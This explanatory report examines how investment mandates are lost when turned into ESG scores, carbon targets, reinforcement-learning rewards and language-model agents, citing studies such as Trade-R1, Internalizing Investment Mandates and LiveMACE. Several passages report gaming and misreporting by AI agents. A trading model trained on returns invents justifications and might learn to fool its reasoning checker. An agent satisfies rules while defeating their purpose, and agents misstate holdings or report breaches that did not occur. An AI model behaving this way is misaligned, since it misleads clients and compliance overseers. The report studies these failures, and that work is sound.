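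When a client asks for companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, the choice of rating agency also matters, because agencies disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, with pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that about a third of the companies in one agency's top half are in another's bottom half. Switching agencies could therefore replace much of the portfolio without any change in the mandate.

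"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" attributes 56% of the disagreement between ESG raters to measuring the same thing differently, 38% to covering different issues and 6% to weighting them differently. Averaging several ratings may help with the measurement differences, but it can't settle what a rating should cover, so the client needs to say which issues matter.

### Meeting a carbon target by changing sectors

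Many funds promise to reduce their carbon intensity. This is usually the average of each company's emissions divided by its revenue, weighted by the company's share of the portfolio. Suppose a fund has promised to halve its carbon intensity. The intensities below are in tonnes of carbon dioxide per €1 million of revenue.

| Sector | Intensity | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power companies | 2,000 | 10% | 3% |
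| Industry | 300 | 20% | 20% |
| Software | 20 | 70% | 77% |
| Fund's carbon intensity | | 274 | 135 |

Moving seven percentage points of the fund from power companies to software meets the target, although no company has cut its emissions. If the fund had kept its holdings and every power company had cut its intensity by a quarter, the fund's figure would have fallen by only 18%. An optimiser will therefore usually sell the heaviest emitters, including those improving fastest.

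Whether that is a proxy failure depends on the client's aim. A client worried about future carbon taxes has reduced its exposure to them, but one who wants emissions to fall may have achieved very little. The manager can separate the two effects:

change in intensity = sum of (change in weight × old intensity) + sum of (new weight × change in intensity)

In the table, the change in weights accounts for the entire fall. Even the other term is imperfect, because if a company's revenue rises by 10% and its emissions stay the same, its reported intensity falls by 9%.

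EU rules for Paris-aligned benchmarks, indexes designed around the Paris climate agreement, partly close this gap. Such an index must hold at least as large a share in high-impact sectors as the market it draws from. But the rules treat these sectors as one group, which includes both electricity and retail. If the fund moved the same seven points from power companies to supermarkets with a carbon intensity of 50, its own intensity would still fall by half. Fixing each sector's weight would prevent that and make the manager favour cleaner companies within each sector.

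### What regulators expect when AI is involved

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI rather than writing new thresholds for it. ESMA said in May 2024 that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions affecting retail clients, whether people or AI tools make them. It expects firms to act in clients' best interest, test their systems and keep records of how they use AI. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, recommended in its 2021 guidance for fund managers that regulators require firms to name senior managers responsible for AI, test and monitor algorithms continuously, check data quality, oversee outside suppliers and disclose how they use AI. The guidance isn't binding. Its recommendations on data and suppliers cover much of what went wrong at WisdomTree.

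In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring advisers and brokers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they use predictive technology with investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so an algorithm that favours the firm's own products is subject to the adviser's general fiduciary duty but not to a special test.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies on broad standards, naming the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people accountable. In January 2026 it began a review, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) summarises the result, published on 6 July. The review predicts that people will delegate more financial decisions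 to AI, which may carry them out within agreed limits, and reports that one in five UK adults is already open to this. Its seven recommendations include monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the rules to it.

These are recommendations to the FCA's board, so they don't yet bind any firm. The review considers the principles-based framework a credible foundation, but concludes that supervising firms one at a time is no longer enough because many depend on the same AI systems (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*). Funds face a danger like the one in the earlier example of ten managers with one forecasting model, where each could stay within every legal limit while they all bought the same shares.

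In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to stay unchanged, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. It also expects the FCA to review within three to six months which activities need its authorisation, and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. Those examples could give designers more specific guidance than a general duty does, but a firm that coded them as a checklist would have the same problem as the robo-adviser with its 0.10-point limit.

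## When does a reinforcement-learning reward express the mandate?

The pension trustees will judge their manager after three years. A reinforcement-learning agent that trades monthly receives 36 rewards in that time and learns to maximise their expected total. The reward expresses the mandate only if a higher expected total also means a better three-year result for the trustees.

### Objectives that split into steps

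Some objectives can be split exactly into a reward for each period. If the monthly reward is the logarithm of the fund's growth, the 36 rewards add up to the logarithm of its growth over three years. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) also subtracts the market's log return at each step, so the total measures how far the agent beat the market. Provided the agent's trades don't move prices, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes learning easier because an agent that holds the asset receives zero each day instead of a large random number.

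Other objectives for final wealth split if the agent can see its current wealth. Let U(W) be the value the client puts on wealth W. The designer rewards each step with the change in U, and the intermediate values cancel:

[U(W₁) − U(W₀)] + [U(W₂) − U(W₁)] + … + [U(W_T) − U(W_T₋₁)] = U(W_T) − U(W₀)

Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, build their reward this way and include wealth in what the agent observes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a reward based only on the current state and action generally cannot turn a risk-neutral total into any of the standard risk-averse utilities. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already gained, so the state has to include those gains. A fund can easily supply this information because its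 manager always knows roughly what it is worth.

Even the trustees' 1.5% target can be written as a sum of rewards over time. The agent could receive 1 at the end of the third year if the average active return is at least 1.5%, and 0 otherwise, so its expected total reward would be the probability of meeting the target. But this reward would also encourage the late risk-taking described earlier.

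Risk measures are harder to split across periods. Gelissen and Yuan subtract a penalty for each period's expected shortfall, but these penalties don't add up to the expected shortfall of the total loss. Suppose a fund has an independent 5% chance of losing €10 million in each of two months. Its 95% expected shortfall is €10 million for each month, which adds up to €20 million. The expected shortfall of the total two-month loss is only €10.5 million, because the fund would rarely lose money in both months.

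### Why variance does not split

Variance measures how far possible outcomes lie from their average, but a single run through the market produces only one outcome. Adding up the variance of each step gives the total variance if the steps are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the sum leaves out how later gains offset or reinforce earlier ones.

Suppose a fund gains 5% or loses 3% in the first year, with equal odds. Its expected return for the second year is 0% after a gain and 2% after a loss, with volatility of 4% either way. The variance within each year is 16 (in squared percentage points), so if a reward penalises each year separately, the penalised variance adds up to 32. But the second year partly offsets the first. The expected two-year total is 5% after a good first year and −1% after a bad one, which gives a variance of 9. Adding the second year's 16 gives a two-year variance of 25. The separate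 penalties overstate this by 28%, and an agent trained on them will invest too little in an asset that recovers after losses.

A cruder error is to penalise the squared return instead of the variance. Designers do this because they can calculate the squared return from one observation, while variance requires the mean. The average squared return equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so this also penalises the agent for a high average return. The size of the error depends on the length of the time step. The table assumes independent returns and ignores compounding.

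| Step | Mean | Volatility | Extra penalty, as a share of variance | Position the agent takes, as a share of the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Month | 1% | 4% | 6% | 94% |
| Year | 12% | 13.9% | 75% | 57% |

As a fraction of the variance, the extra penalty is the square of the ratio of mean to volatility. For active returns with an annual information ratio of 0.5, this is 2% with monthly steps and 25% with yearly ones. The pension manager can therefore ignore this error if the agent receives its reward monthly.

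### When today's best plan is not tomorrow's

Variance causes a second difficulty, even if returns are independent from year to year. An investor has €100 to invest over two years. Shares gain 30% or lose 10% each year with equal odds, and cash earns nothing. The investor's objective is the expected gain minus 1/32 of the variance.

| Plan | In shares, year 1 | Year 2 after a gain | Year 2 after a loss | Expected gain | Variance | Score |
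|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan at the start | €50 | €20 | €60 | €9 | 144 | 4.5 |
| Best plan the investor will keep to | €40 | €40 | €40 | €8 | 128 | 4.0 |
| Start with the first, then reconsider | €50 | €40 | €40 | €9 | 164 | 3.9 |

The first plan cuts risk after a gain and raises it after a loss, which pulls the final results closer together. Once the first year is over, the investor no longer has that reason to adjust the risk. Czichowsky (2012), in *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time*, explains that the investor chose the later trades partly to offset the risk of the earlier ones, whose outcome is now known. An investor who chooses again at that point will hold €40 whatever happened in the first year, and ends up with the worst score of the three.

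Economists call the first plan precommitment. They call the second an equilibrium because at each date the investor chooses the best action given what they will do later. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation* (2019) notes that precommitment has the higher value at the start, but somebody has to enforce it. Although a program will raise the holding to €60 after a loss, trustees who review the fund every year may well stop it, so the equilibrium seems the safer target for them. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) offers a general method for learning equilibria and tests it on mean-variance portfolios, among other problems.

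"Maximise return minus a penalty for variance" is therefore an incomplete instruction over several periods, since it doesn't determine which plan the client wants.

### Auditing the reward separately from the learning

If an agent does something the mandate doesn't call for, the reward may be wrong or the agent may have learned it badly. Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, developed an audit that separates the two. Their target is the equilibrium for expected final wealth minus φ (phi) times its variance. For independent returns, they recover it with the reward

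Y − φ(1 − ν)Y²

Y is the gain from one step, scaled up to its value at the final date. With a single asset, ν (nu) is the squared mean return divided by the average squared return. In the yearly case above, ν is 43%, so the penalty falls to 57% of φ, which exactly cancels the 75% excess.

If returns depend on the state of the market, the reward must also include how each gain moves with later gains, as in the example of the fund that recovers. Tavakoli and colleagues estimate this from pairs of independent simulated observations. On average, half the squared difference between the two equals the variance, so the agent doesn't need to know the mean. They add to each observation an estimate of the gains still to come, made by a part of the agent called the critic.

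The audit then limits how much better the agent could have done:

√G ≤ A ÷ (2√φ × H) + (√φ ÷ 2) × S

- G is the most the objective could improve if the agent changed one action and kept its later policy.
- A measures how strongly the agent's own estimates still favour a different action.
- H is what a euro gained now will have grown to by the final date.
- S limits how much the critic's errors differ from one market state to another.

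An error that is the same in every state does no harm because it doesn't affect which action looks best, but errors that vary between states can hide a bad policy. In one constructed case, the agent's estimates favoured no change, so A was zero and training appeared complete, yet changing one action would have improved the objective by 0.103. The formula can be used without knowing the best policy.

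Tavakoli and colleagues tested the corrected reward in nine artificial two-state markets, training every version from 20 random starting points. The corrected network's policy was 59.2% closer to the equilibrium than that of a network whose reward penalised each step's variance separately, and the largest gain available from changing one action was 81.4% smaller. More data reduces learning errors but doesn't restore a term that the reward omits. In a related test with simpler agents, 64 times as much data cut the uncorrected agent's distance from the equilibrium from 1.50 to 0.59 and the corrected agent's from 1.44 to 0.16.

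They repeated the comparison in two of the markets with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The correction reduced the distance by 33.3% and the available gain by 49.8%, so PPO also benefits, though less.

The historical test used a simpler one-period objective on sets of 10, 30 and 49 US industry portfolios over 432 months, with seven ways of estimating covariances. Correcting the reward made the portfolios match the stated objective almost perfectly in all 21 combinations of portfolio set and covariance estimator, but it didn't improve investment results. For the ten-industry set, the Sharpe ratio was 0.570 with the correction and 0.573 with the plain squared-return penalty. It was 0.622 for equal weighting and 0.645 for a portfolio that minimised variance and ignored expected returns.

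The objective used average returns estimated from ten years of data. Those estimates are mostly noise, and an agent trained on a better reward follows them more closely. An aligned reward gives the client the trade-off they asked for, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. The historical test also doesn't show that the multi-period method works in real markets, because it involved no multi-period learning.

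### An inconclusive validation

Tavakoli and colleagues also work through a risk manager's decision. The mandate allows a possible improvement of at most 0.001 from changing any one action, and the manager wants 95% confidence that the agent is within that limit. After 786,432 fresh observations, the upper bound on this improvement was 0.004992 for one trained agent, so the manager can't approve the agent but hasn't shown that it fails either. The simulator's exact figure was 0.000506, so the agent was within the limit. It would have passed with a tolerance of 0.01.

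Collecting that many monthly observations would take 65,536 years, and the method also requires them to be independent. A firm can therefore run this audit only in a simulator. The audit tests whether the agent pursues the objective in the simulated market, but not whether the real market behaves the same way.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee successful learning either. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO as a broker in a trading game with a known best strategy, using a reward derived exactly from the broker's final payoff. When random client orders were present, the best strategy earned 0.13 on average and PPO lost about 7. The network was large enough to represent the right actions, because it could copy them when shown examples. But its critic ranked two nearby actions correctly only 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When a formula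 for the best policy exists, a firm has little reason to train an agent.

### From the differential Sharpe ratio to composite rewards

The Sharpe ratio describes a whole record, so an agent can't receive it step by step. In the late 1990s Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used a substitute they called the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes a running Sharpe ratio:

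D = [B × (R − A) − ½A × (R² − B)] ÷ (B − A²)^(3/2)

R is the latest return, A is a running average of past returns and B is a running average of their squares. Both averages give more weight to recent returns, and the designer chooses how quickly the weight on older returns declines.

They trained a system on this reward to switch between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills each month and to bet against the index at times. From 1970 to 1994 it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 after trading costs, compared with 0.34 for holding the index. Much of the advantage came from avoiding a few large falls, including those of 1974 and 1987.

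If past returns average 1% a month with volatility of 4%, the formula's reward peaks at a monthly return of 17%, and a return of 40% earns a negative reward. If the past average is negative, the R² term changes sign, so the agent gains from volatility itself, the same incentive described earlier for managers with poor records.

Later designers combined several measures. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose

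w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside risk + w₃ × return above the benchmark ÷ beta + w₄ × Treynor ratio

The Treynor ratio divides the portfolio's return above the risk-free rate by its beta, which is its sensitivity to the market. Downside risk measures only losses.

Three of the four terms rise with the average return, so equal weights favour return. The units also affect the balance, because with daily data the formulas from Srivastava and colleagues give a yearly return and Treynor ratio but a daily downside risk. A portfolio with volatility of 16% a year has a daily downside risk of about 0.7%. With equal weights and a beta of 1, the agent would accept twice the volatility for about 0.4 percentage points more return a year. Few trustees would agree to that. Srivastava and colleagues suggest rescaling the terms to comparable sizes, but rescaling changes the trade-off just as changing the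 weights does. Dividing by beta creates another loophole, because an agent that can cut its beta towards zero can make two of the terms enormous.

They choose the weights by trying many combinations and comparing the agents' risk and return on historical data. Choosing among them requires a view on how much return a unit of risk is worth, which the weights were supposed to express. If they simply pick whatever did best, the weights reflect past markets rather than the client, and the search adds to the backtest overfitting described earlier. The results don't settle the matter, because they come mostly from single shares, and one comparison measures an agent trading Broadcom against the long-run return of the S&P 500 rather than against holding Broadcom.

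A better way to set a weight is to ask the trustees a question they can answer, as when the tracking error they would accept determined λ. But even well-chosen weights can't express every mandate. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can rank policies by several goals only if the ranking amounts to a fixed weighted sum, which rules out "reach this threshold first, then maximise return" except in trivial cases. A penalty can still make the same policy rank first, as a shadow price does for a cap, but it will rank the other policies differently. Since trained agents rarely find the best policy, those differences affect what the client gets.

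### Rewards dominated by market noise

Even a well-specified reward carries little information about any single decision. With an information ratio of 0.5 and tracking error of 3%, the pension manager's expected active return over ten trading days is 0.06%, with a standard deviation of 0.6%, so the active return is positive about 54% of the time. An agent that learns from these returns will often receive a reward for a bad decision.

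*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a language model that reads financial news and picks shares. The market reward, r, is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the index's, after trading costs. A second language model gives the reasoning a score, s, from 0 to 1. This score is the average of three checks: whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence.

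Multiplying r by s looks natural but backfires. If the portfolio loses 4%, good reasoning gives a reward of −4 and worthless reasoning gives 0, so the model learns to reason badly when it expects a loss. In the experiment, the average reasoning score was 0.71 for profitable decisions and 0.58 for losing ones. Sun and colleagues instead use

r × (0.5 + s) for gains, and r × (2 − s) for losses

Poor reasoning now shrinks a gain and enlarges a loss. The researchers also tried a fixed bonus, r + 2s. They trained all versions on Chinese shares and tested them from July to October 2025.

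| Training | Return, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Fixed bonus for reasoning | 39.4% | 0.4% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Reward scaled by reasoning | 37.8% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 8.0% |

Training on market returns alone made the model invent far more of its justifications, and the reasoning checks prevented this in China. The evidence that the checks lead to better investing is weak. On US shares, which no version had trained on, the untrained model earned more than all the trained ones, although its lead over the model trained with the scaled reward is well within the variation between runs. The test also covered only four months, when markets were rising, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the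 checker.

The scaled reward can also encourage risk-taking. With perfect reasoning, a 4% gain counts as 6 and a 4% loss as −4, so an even bet between them has a positive expected reward despite an expected return of zero. The formula also has no term for volatility or tracking error. It can filter out some lucky decisions, but someone would still have to add the client's mandate.

### Learning the limits or correcting each trade

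Many mandate rules concern only what the fund holds, so a program can check them exactly. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn such rules well enough to follow them unaided. The agent divides money among ten exchange-traded funds each day. Six rules apply, and their thresholds depend on whether a statistical model classifies the market as bull, bear or crisis.

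| What the rules limit | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Commodities | No minimum | At least 5% | At least 15% |
| Concentration (sum of squared weights) | At most 0.35 | At most 0.28 | At most 0.40 |

No single portfolio satisfies all three columns, because a bull market requires at least 40% in shares and a crisis allows at most 30%.

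One version of the agent had a reward that penalized breaches of the rules. Yıldız and colleagues propose a different version, which keeps the original reward and adds a separate term to the training objective. Each training step draws eight portfolios from the agent's current policy, estimates the probability that they satisfy the rules, and adjusts the policy to raise that probability. They trained on data up to 2020 and tested from January 2021 to May 2026 without correcting any trades. The figures for trained agents are averages over five runs, and the Sharpe ratios assume a risk-free rate of zero.

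| Strategy | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without rules | 96.2% | 116% | 0.76 |
| Agent without rules, told the market regime | 97.9% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Separate rule term in training | 4.8% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Simple rule-following allocator | 0% | 58% | 0.80 |
| Equal weighting | 7.2% | 70% | 0.88 |

The penalty performs poorly on compliance because the agent breaches a limit whenever the extra return outweighs the penalty. Shares did well in the test period, so breaking the limit on shares was often worthwhile. A heavier penalty might have worked better, but Yıldız and colleagues report only one weight for it, while they tried several weights for their own term.

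Their method cuts breaches sharply but earned only 40%, against 92% to 116% for the agents without rules. Much of that gap comes from the mandate itself, which forces the fund to hold bonds and commodities. But the rule-following allocator, which uses no learning, obeyed the same mandate, earned 58% and had a higher Sharpe ratio than every constrained agent. It starts from equal weights and changes them only as far as the current rules require. A portfolio that kept equal target weights and ignored the rules breached them on 7.2% of days, all during crises, so the trained agent's 4.8% is only a modest improvement.

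A rate of 4.8% also means about 12 days in breach a year, which no compliance department would accept for a hard constraint. Yıldız and colleagues agree that a live system needs a check that corrects trades before execution. They see learned compliance as a way to reduce how much the check has to change, which has some value. If an agent proposes 70% in shares during a crisis and the check cuts it to 30%, the fund holds a portfolio the agent never evaluated. The correction matters much less if the agent proposes 32%.

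Making the correction during training has much the same effect and guarantees compliance with any rule the program can check. Gelissen and Yuan convert every action into a permitted portfolio before the agent receives its reward, so the agent learns from what the fund will actually hold. This looks like the better design for limits on holdings, and it leaves the reward to express the trade-off between return and risk. But the guarantee depends on the data behind the check. The allocator's perfect compliance record means that it followed the rules for the regime the statistical model identified. If the model detects a crisis a week late, the portfolio will also change a week late.

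An agent can also comply perfectly with the rules without serving their purpose. When Yıldız and colleagues widened the permitted ranges until they overlapped, breaches fell to zero, but the agent kept only 7% of its original shift between regimes. It had found one portfolio that was allowed in every regime and stayed close to it. Trustees who wrote separate crisis rules to make the fund more defensive would see no breaches in the compliance report, even though the portfolio barely reacted. A designer can check for overlapping ranges before training and ask the trustees whether they want the portfolio to change or only to stay within bounds.

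## Can a language model work from the mandate as written?

All the methods so far require someone to turn the mandate into a formula, a limit or a reward. A language model can take the document itself, so in principle it could manage the portfolio from the trustees' own words. It would have to read the mandate correctly, keep its trades within it, and tell the trustees accurately how it did so, and a model can do some of these well and others badly.

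### One IPS for 44 agents

Ang and colleagues designed a self-driving portfolio in which 44 agents carry out a strategic asset allocation under one IPS. Judging by their roles, one agent classifies the state of the economy, 18 forecast one asset class each, one estimates covariances, and 21 build portfolios by different methods. The other three are a risk officer, a chief investment officer and a "meta agent", which later compares the forecasts with actual returns. Ordinary code does the calculations, while language models make judgments such as how far to trust each forecast. For US growth shares, a blend of several methods gave an expected return of 8.2%, which the model cut to 6.2% because the shares were expensive.

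The 21 portfolio agents each review two rivals and then vote. The investment officer combines their portfolios and writes a memo for the board. The meta agent may rewrite the other agents' prompts and code, but not the IPS or the compliance files.

The example IPS has three layers: the permitted assets, the objectives, and a limit on tracking error against a benchmark of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The permitted assets and the tracking-error limit are hard constraints. The objectives are soft targets, and the memo has to justify any miss. A run in March 2026 gave this result:

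| Part of the IPS | Type | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | Hard | 18 asset classes | Only these |
| Tracking error | Hard | At most 6% | 2.41% |
| Expected return | Soft | Inflation plus 3–4% | 6.87%, or inflation plus 3.9% if inflation is 3% |
| Volatility | Soft | 8–12% | 7.54% |
| Worst drawdown | Soft | At most 25% | 25.6%, simulated over 1996–2026 |

The portfolio's volatility is below the 8% target, while its drawdown exceeds the 25% target. Moving some of its 8.1% cash into the other holdings would raise volatility to 8% but increase the drawdown to about 27%. Adding enough cash to reduce the drawdown to 25% would lower volatility to about 7.4%. The two targets conflict for this mix of assets, and the IPS doesn't say which takes priority.

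Agents may miss a soft target if that better serves the "overriding objective" of the IPS. That objective has no number, so in practice a language model decides what it is. Here the agents chose lower volatility because the economy seemed late in its cycle. Trustees might well agree with that choice, but they could make it themselves by ranking the targets in advance.

Compliance with the IPS is "non-negotiable" for the investment officer, yet it makes up only 15% of the score this agent gives each of the 21 portfolios. The score alone therefore can't enforce a hard limit. A portfolio with no marks for compliance and full marks for everything else would score 85 out of 100, while a fully compliant portfolio that earned 80% of the other marks would score 83.

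The two rules are compatible if the score ranks the individual portfolios and a separate pass-or-fail test applies to the final mix. This works for tracking error because a mix's tracking error never exceeds the weighted average of its portfolios' tracking errors. A mix can therefore include a small holding in a portfolio above 6% and still be well below 6% itself. In the March run, the investment officer put 2.7% of the mix into a deliberately contrarian portfolio with a simulated drawdown of 46.3%. Ang and colleagues have the risk officer enforce the hard limits, but it is itself an agent, so a final check in ordinary code would be a firmer guarantee.

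Ang and colleagues present the run as an illustration, not as evidence of good performance. Another run for the same date could give different numbers, and no back-test can be clean because language models have already learned what markets did. The benchmark's simulated drawdown was worse than the portfolio's, at 34.3%, mainly because the benchmark holds 60% in shares and the portfolio 44.9%. Ang and colleagues think an investment chief would worry most about errors that the agents share. If the agents all run on the same language model, 21 methods could amount to one hidden bet. They also think a board might approve the memo without questioning it, so they suggest that the committee record its response to each deviation.

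### Translating "conservative" into limits

A firm can reduce the room for interpretation by translating the client's words once, before trading starts. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that each manage $1 million of S&P 500 shares without borrowing or short positions.

| Client's word | Most in one company | Most companies | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
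| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None required |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | None required |

If the client writes something longer, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model fills in the same fields and gives a confidence level. The system flags an unclear or contradictory mandate and treats it as a balanced mandate. Ordinary code then trims every proposed portfolio to fit the limits.

The enforcement is sound, but the translation is doubtful for a real retiree. Suppose the share market has a volatility of 16%, each company adds an independent 30%, and each fund divides its money equally among the largest permitted number of companies. The conservative fund then has a volatility of about 15%, the balanced one 17% and the aggressive one 19%. The robo-adviser's "cautious" portfolio in an earlier section, with 20% in shares and 80% in bonds, has a volatility of about 6%. If shares fell by half and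 bonds held their value, the conservative fund would lose 45% and the cautious portfolio 10%.

None of the fields covers bonds, the client's horizon or the income they need to withdraw. These omissions are reasonable in a test of share selection, but an adviser who copied the table would have the wrong limits, even if they were enforced perfectly. The fallback is also risky, because a nervous client who writes unclearly gets a more aggressive portfolio than one who writes "conservative", so it would be better to ask the client what they meant.

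The models kept to the numerical limits they were given. Five models built 90 portfolios under the balanced mandate, and none exceeded the 10% or 20-company limit before the code adjusted them. The code trimmed 37 portfolios to meet a liquidity limit that the models hadn't been given.

For the investment test, six language-model analysts scored up to 50 shares, and the five models each built a portfolio from the same scores and held it from 2 March to 1 May 2026. When the analysts ran on GPT-5 and scored all 50 shares, four of the five models beat an equal-weighted portfolio of the highest-scoring shares, and the best returned 12.5% against 7.2% for equal weighting. When the analysts ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, none did, and the best returned 7.0% against 8.0%. In this test, the quality of the analysts' scores mattered more than which model built the portfolio.

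In a separate test with daily trading, two models had returns after costs that beat the 5.8% return of an S&P 500 fund, and two others beat it only before costs. Cai and colleagues don't claim that this proves investment skill, because the results cover two months and don't account for the effect of trades on prices.

### Reading a mandate and doing the sums

*FinSkillBench* uses longer mandates and tests translation separately from calculation. In one task, the model must turn a request, such as tracking the benchmark within 3% with at most 5% in one company and no short positions, into the right settings for an optimiser. In others, it checks a portfolio against a mandate, finds trades that would fix a breach, or calculates the best permitted portfolio.

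*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) ran nine models on each task under three conditions: with no help, with procedures the model first had to write itself, and with procedures and tested scripts experts prepared. A perfect score is 1, and the averages exclude one model that failed every task.

| Task | No help | Self-written procedures | Prepared procedures and scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a mandate into optimiser settings | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.872 |
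| Check a portfolio against a mandate | 0.597 | 0.651 | 0.775 |
| Find trades that cure a breach | 0.438 | 0.478 | 0.558 |
| Calculate the best portfolio within limits | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.505 |

The models did best at translation and worst at calculation. But the translation scores are somewhat generous, because a number counts as correct if it is within 20% of the right one. A model that turned a 3% tracking-error limit into 3.5% would get full marks for that setting, and the manager could breach the mandate without any warning. The calculation task is much stricter, because a model scores zero unless it also reports correctly which limits its portfolio meets.

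The models received the written procedures and the scripts together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The size of the gain also depends on the software around the model. When Bek and colleagues repeated the comparison in a different agent framework with eight models, the average for risk-management tasks rose from 0.325 to 0.785, compared with a rise from 0.269 to 0.486 in the original framework. For a pension fund, these results support having the model propose the optimiser settings, a person check them against the mandate, and the optimiser do the calculation.

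### Repairing a portfolio that breaks the limits

If a model does propose a portfolio itself, code can find the nearest one that meets the limits. Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, tested this with 16 exchange-traded funds and three types of client. Each request also contained a bias, such as a strong preference for technology or small companies. The clients had these caps:

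| Client | Volatility | Annual fees | Largest fund | Largest sector | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 6% | 0.20% | 25% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 10% | 0.30% | 35% | 40% | 0.18 |
| Aggressive | 14% | 0.40% | 45% | 50% | 0.25 |

The conservative share portfolio in the previous example has volatility of about 15%, which would be too risky even for the aggressive client here. The same word can therefore lead to very different portfolios, depending on who wrote the table that defines it.

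Three fairly small models produced 189 drafts for the final test, and 67.2% broke at least one cap. Having the model write five drafts and keeping the one that least exceeded the caps helped most with aggressive clients, whose breach rate fell from 47.6% to 4.8%. Every draft for a conservative client still broke a cap, whichever model or prompting method produced it.

The repair minimises the sum of squared differences between the draft and final weights, plus a very small penalty on variance, subject to the caps. This eliminated the breaches. The median correction, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 0.066, which is like moving about 5% of the money from one fund to another. Kukreja and colleagues take this as a sign that the repair usually preserves the intent of the draft.

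That is harder to accept for conservative clients. The average correction to their portfolios ranged from 0.220 to 0.462 across the models and methods, equivalent to moving 16% to 33% of the money between two funds. One draft for a conservative client put everything into a broad US bond fund. The fund owns many bonds but counts as a single holding under the concentration cap. Only three of the 16 funds hold bonds, and under a cap of 0.12 they can make up at most 56% of the portfolio. Repairing this draft means moving at least 44% of the client's money into shares, property or gold. The caps are a proxy for safety, but meeting them here may make the portfolio less suitable for a cautious client.

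The repair also keeps as much of the draft as the caps allow, including the bias. A draft for an aggressive client had 45% in a technology fund, the most allowed for any one fund. The method doesn't include return forecasts, trading costs or taxes, so it can't measure whether the original idea was any good.

### Obeying the rules and explaining how

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance and explanation separately in a live test from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Five models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares in simulated accounts of $10,000, making new decisions every four hours. In one version, the models had to follow hard rules from the system and the client, then softer client preferences, and list every rule they had checked before trading.

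A program tested the trades against the rules. A language model then graded the agent's explanations, using the program's findings as the correct answers. The grade depended on whether the agent had identified the relevant rules and dealt properly with conflicts between them.

| Model | Rounds that met every hard rule | Explanation score (0–1) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0.88 | 3.5% |
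| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.62 | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 0.78 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.68 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 0.51 | 4.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 complied almost as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but explained its decisions much less well. On 2 May it sold small holdings in two cryptocurrencies, cut a third holding by $500 and bought $489 of bitcoin. The program found no breach of any hard or soft rule, but the model cited no rule in any of its 30 turns. Zhao and colleagues call this silent compliance. Some of the model's other compliant decisions relied on incorrect figures for its own holdings, so it may have complied partly by luck.

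The grading also penalises an agent for reporting a breach that the program did not find. An invented breach could lead to needless trades or a false report to the client. A compliance officer should therefore compare the agent's account with an independent check of the portfolio, even when the explanation sounds confident. The exact explanation scores also call for some caution, because other grading models produced broadly similar rankings but different scores, with Gemini's ranging from 0.65 to 0.88.

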